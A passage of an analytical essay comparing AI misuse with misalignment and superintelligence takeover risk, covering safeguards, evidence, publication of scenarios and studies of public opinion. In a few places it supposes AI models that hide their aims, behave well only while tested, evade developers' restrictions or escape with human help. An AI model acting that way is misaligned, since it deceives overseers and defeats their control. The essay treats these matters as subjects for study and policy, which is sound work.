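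*Humanity in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that we should become more sceptical that a catastrophe is near because, after sixty years of warnings, nobody has seen AI improve itself in a runaway loop or scheme strategically against people. But this absence counts as evidence only if we would have expected to see such behaviour by now, and no one who feared superintelligence expected the computers of 1985 to scheme. The last few years are a fairer test, and the evidence from them is mixed. AI now does much of the work of building AI, and models have sometimes evaded their developers' restrictions, although neither amounts to what the scenario predicts.

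The timing of evidence matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. Failed attempts and smaller attacks might warn of misuse, but if a superintelligence concealed its aims, the first conclusive evidence might be the takeover itself. Waiting for better evidence is therefore more dangerous for loss of control than for misuse. Shah and colleagues accept that they have to prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear.

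### The remedies are different

Shah and colleagues sort dangers by which safeguards would work against them. In misuse the adversary is a person, so a company tries to keep dangerous abilities from that person. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for attempts to get round the refusals, limits its most capable models to approved users and protects them from theft. If the adversary is the model, these safeguards aren't enough, and the company also has to train the model to have the intended goals, using other AI systems to help check work that people can't judge unaided. In case that training fails, the company also limits the model's access and monitors its actions, as it would with an untrusted employee.

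Chin makes a similar division. For intentional harm, he lists measures such as checking who a company's customers are and disrupting malicious use. For unintentional harm, he lists finding out why incidents happened and making it clearer who is accountable.

Companies can also test their defences against misuse more reliably than they can test a model for misalignment. They can have their own staff try to defeat the defences. If skilled staff with inside knowledge fail, outsiders will probably find it hard too, although a determined attacker might spend much longer trying. A misaligned model, however, may behave well only while it detects a test, and a superintelligence would also be more capable than its testers.

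These are sound reasons for having different specialists, but both sets of safeguards include monitoring and limits on access. Shah and colleagues say their categories can overlap, such as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it escape from its developer's computers. They would use the safeguards for both dangers in such cases, though they say some combinations may need their own measures.

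A more serious difficulty is that preventing misalignment can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an AI which reliably did what its users wanted would serve someone with terrible aims just as well. A would-be dictator could do little with an AI that ignored instructions. The two argue that many current alignment methods, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

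They don't think this trade-off is unavoidable. Researchers could, in principle, find kinds of alignment that don't make misuse easier. They recommend combining alignment with safeguards that are harder to bypass, limits on what an AI can do and, above all, good governance. But if they are right about current methods, succeeding at alignment might not reduce the total danger, and researchers who measured only one of the two risks would not notice.

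### Misuse depends on fewer disputed claims

Misuse only requires an AI that is more useful to a malicious person than their other sources of help. The AI doesn't need hostile goals, and there doesn't need to be an intelligence explosion. Someone who is convinced by the objections to runaway self-improvement can therefore still take misuse seriously.

Some critics go further and conclude that scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over deserve little attention. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the "Argument from Human Frailty". In this reconstruction, the critics hold that AI can endanger humanity only in combination with human failings, such as malice, recklessness or lack of foresight. They add that we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, and that doing so would reduce the danger from AI.

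Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can work on both problems unless someone shows that doing so would take too many resources. They also doubt that a disaster always requires human failings. Several research groups that don't know about one another might each act sensibly, yet produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but if every technological disaster counts as human failure, the advice to prevent human failure is useless until somebody works out which failures matter. For superintelligence, that means studying the scenarios that the argument was supposed to let researchers set aside.

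Other critics grant that a superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours but expect people to have many chances to stop it. We could choose not to build it, automate the whole economy, or let it control weapons, or we could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues find the chances before superintelligence more promising than those after, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion might get money and help without anyone's permission. If so, people would have to act early, which would be hard to do well if researchers had put off studying the subject until superintelligence arrived.

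Misuse requires fewer premises, so it is clearly the more plausible route to a serious disaster, but much less clearly the more plausible route to extinction. A malicious person with a capable AI might kill a great many people. To cause extinction, that person would have to want everybody dead, usually including themselves, and would still have to reach the last isolated survivors, which RAND identified as difficult.

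A less likely danger can still be the more important one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a misuse disaster that kills a million people, and a 0.1 percent chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion. On average, misuse would cause 100,000 deaths and superintelligence 8 million. But if the chance of the superintelligence disaster is one in a million, its average falls to 8,000. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell whether that chance is 0.1 percent or one in a million, so the calculation can support either priority.

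Researchers can look for policies that don't depend on whether a superintelligent AI could eliminate humanity. The Federation of American Scientists' report describes three views of AI: that it is largely a mirage, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. The report analyses global risks mainly from the second and third views and recommends measures that would be useful across a range of futures, such as giving governments the expertise to test AI companies' claims for themselves.

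### Would any weapon do?

People who study misuse need to know which tools someone might use, because their safeguards apply to particular tools. People who expect a superintelligence to win don't think its choice of tools matters much. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on a comparison with chess, where you can predict the winner without predicting the moves.

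On this view, evidence that a certain weapon could not kill everyone makes little difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has ten possible means of causing extinction, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If research rules one out completely, that chance falls only to 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87 percent.

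The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Nobody knows whether there are ten possible means or none, and their chances of success would not be independent. The main obstacle RAND identifies is that some people are isolated and would try to stay that way, which would hinder almost any attempt. If one obstacle can defeat all ten, adding more means raises the total probability much less than it would if the chances were independent.

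Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the case for extinction can't be tested. They say the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains less evidence for its title than they expected. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their complaint still deserves an answer. A commenter on their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts, which is a fair point about an event that nobody could observe and then report. However, an argument that can't rely on experiments needs premises that people can check in some other way, and they can't check the claim that a superintelligent AI "would find a way".

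*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, another post on the forum, draws a different lesson from chess programs, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Even the best chess program will lose to a good player if it starts with too few pieces. The post's other example is energy, where the physics is so well understood that people would probably have already thought of any power source a superintelligence built, even if they had failed to make it work.

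Life is also less predictable than chess. In a LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one reader argued that when the results of actions are very uncertain, greater intelligence helps only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single contest such as a struggle for the world. Even someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would struggle to make a better forecast of the weather a year ahead. The argument is weaker against an AI that could choose when to act, because it could wait until the odds were overwhelmingly in its favour and prefer plans that didn't depend on unpredictable events.

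Barnett and his colleagues are right that ruling out weapons one at a time can't refute the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone. But researchers can test several of the beliefs that make the claim seem plausible, including the belief that real life resembles chess. They could set successive generations of models against skilled people in contests that involve luck, hidden information and opponents who can refuse to play, such as negotiation or business. The comparison with chess would become more convincing if each new generation won by a wider margin, and less convincing if the margins levelled off while the models kept improving at other things.

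### Should researchers publish detailed scenarios?

A detailed account of how an AI might kill everyone could also give a person ideas. This risk is one reason people who work on biological threats are careful about what they publish. AI models also learn from published text, so some safety researchers want companies to filter weapons-related material out of training data. That material could include a convincing extinction scenario.

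Outsiders can't check arguments that researchers don't publish. Chin complains that most warnings of extinction are comparatively vague, and that hardly anyone explains step by step how AI could get from its present abilities to a worldwide catastrophe. Clear causal pathways would help people decide where to put safeguards. Vagueness also makes weak arguments harder to challenge, because a writer who has no plausible mechanism can always say that describing one would be irresponsible.

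Researchers can publish much of the argument without giving anyone a plan. Readers don't need instructions to judge how many people would survive a disaster, whether an AI could maintain its own machines, or whether it would have a reason to spare people. Researchers could show the remaining details to a small group of independent reviewers and publish the reviewers' conclusions. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than having to trust the researchers alone.

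This kind of secrecy protects against misuse much more than against superintelligence. A malicious person might learn something from published research, but an AI that greatly exceeded the best humans would hardly need it. The danger of publishing is a reason to be careful with results, but not to avoid the research.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics also object that discussing extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that people were already dying because of AI, and blamed lost jobs, surveillance, false information and the growing power of a few. *Humanity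 in the Age of AI* quotes the remark with approval.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had another 4,800 in the United States.

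Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

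The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read these headlines.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeat in June |
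|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 in May, is what the critics would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests at the usual 5 percent standard, we should expect three or four false alarms even if the headlines had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, the fall just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in June. The only change in the table that clearly met the corrected standard was the rise of 0.18 in February.

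Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and that present harms were more likely. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But they measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of coverage, and the critics worry mainly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

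The best evidence on institutions is less systematic. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They accept that work on present problems and work on catastrophic risk could conflict to some extent. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a takeover.

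Warnings about extinction may not even attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that such warnings had not led to lasting public action, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. All this evidence dates from before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of how the coverage affected the time legislators spend on other AI problems.

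Even if discussion of extinction did crowd out everything else, that would be a reason to discuss it less, but it would have no bearing on whether extinction could happen. The same objection applies to research on worst-case misuse, since a worldwide AI-assisted attack is also a future danger that competes with present harms for attention.

### What a sharp separation misses

Some defences work no matter who is behind an attack. In his Scientific American article, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving surveillance for pandemics, because both would lower the risk of extinction from AI or any other cause. He also supports AI safety research, and argues that even people who doubt AI could cause human extinction have reason to support it, because the same precautions would prevent smaller and more certain harms. He opposes a complete halt to AI development because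 people care a great deal about its benefits.

The table compares his two suggestions with three of the safeguards that AI companies use.

| Measure | Effect on misuse by people | Effect on an AI with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Limits the damage anyone can do | Limits it equally |
| Better pandemic surveillance | Gives earlier warning of an outbreak | Gives the same warning |
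| Protecting models from theft | Keeps them away from malicious people | Makes it harder for an AI to escape with a person's help |
| Monitoring what models do | Can reveal harmful requests | Can reveal actions that nobody requested |
| Training models to do what users want | May make misuse easier | Makes conflicting goals less likely |

Only the last measure requires a government to choose between the two dangers. One that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible could still adopt the first four.

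The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks the usual division is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology may be cheap, easy to use and capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". No one knows of one, and perhaps none exists. But if one does, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence that sped up science might discover it centuries sooner than people would have.

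Nielsen says that too much emphasis on rogue AI has led people to make two mistakes. Some dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that machines would escape human control. Others accept that possibility and focus on alignment, which makes AI more attractive to customers and so brings superintelligence closer. His example is a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, and that success helped start the present race. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but is not the same as swimming fast.

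The trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe concerns what people would do with an aligned AI. Nielsen goes further, arguing that alignment work speeds up the development of all powerful AI, aligned or not. Companies and armed forces could also adapt the same methods to build systems with fewer restrictions. One aligned superintelligence would then offer little protection, because others would follow.

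Nielsen worries that AI will increase destructive power faster than laws and institutions can adapt. He agrees that people have usually managed to deal with dangerous inventions as they appeared, and he expects this to continue for a while. In a postscript criticising his own essay, he concedes that someone in 5000 BCE would have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. That prediction would have been wrong, because government improved as well.

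Nielsen is right that doubts about rogue AI don't rule out danger from superintelligence, but he goes too far in treating who is in control as secondary. Most people who seek power want to live and want others to be alive to obey them. They can be frightened, bribed or arrested, and they usually need accomplices who might refuse. Few of these restraints would work on an AI that could maintain itself and had no use for people. The same destructive power could therefore be more likely to lead to extinction if an AI controlled it than if a person did. Nielsen's argument also depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, and RAND's doubts about whether known weapons could kill everyone apply to a human attacker as much as to an AI.

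The Federation of American Scientists' report suggests why misuse is hard to separate from this scenario in practice. Security analysts normally distinguish a threat, such as a hostile group, from a vulnerability, such as an unlocked door. Poor oversight of a powerful AI is a vulnerability, but the AI may then become a threat itself, which an analyst who listed only human enemies would miss.

Nielsen suggests that researchers choose what to work on by asking whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governments, institutions and defences elsewhere. He admits that he can't see a complete path to safety through the second kind of work. Better pandemic surveillance and independent experts able to examine companies' claims would both meet his test, and neither requires anyone to settle whether the next great danger will come from a person or a machine.
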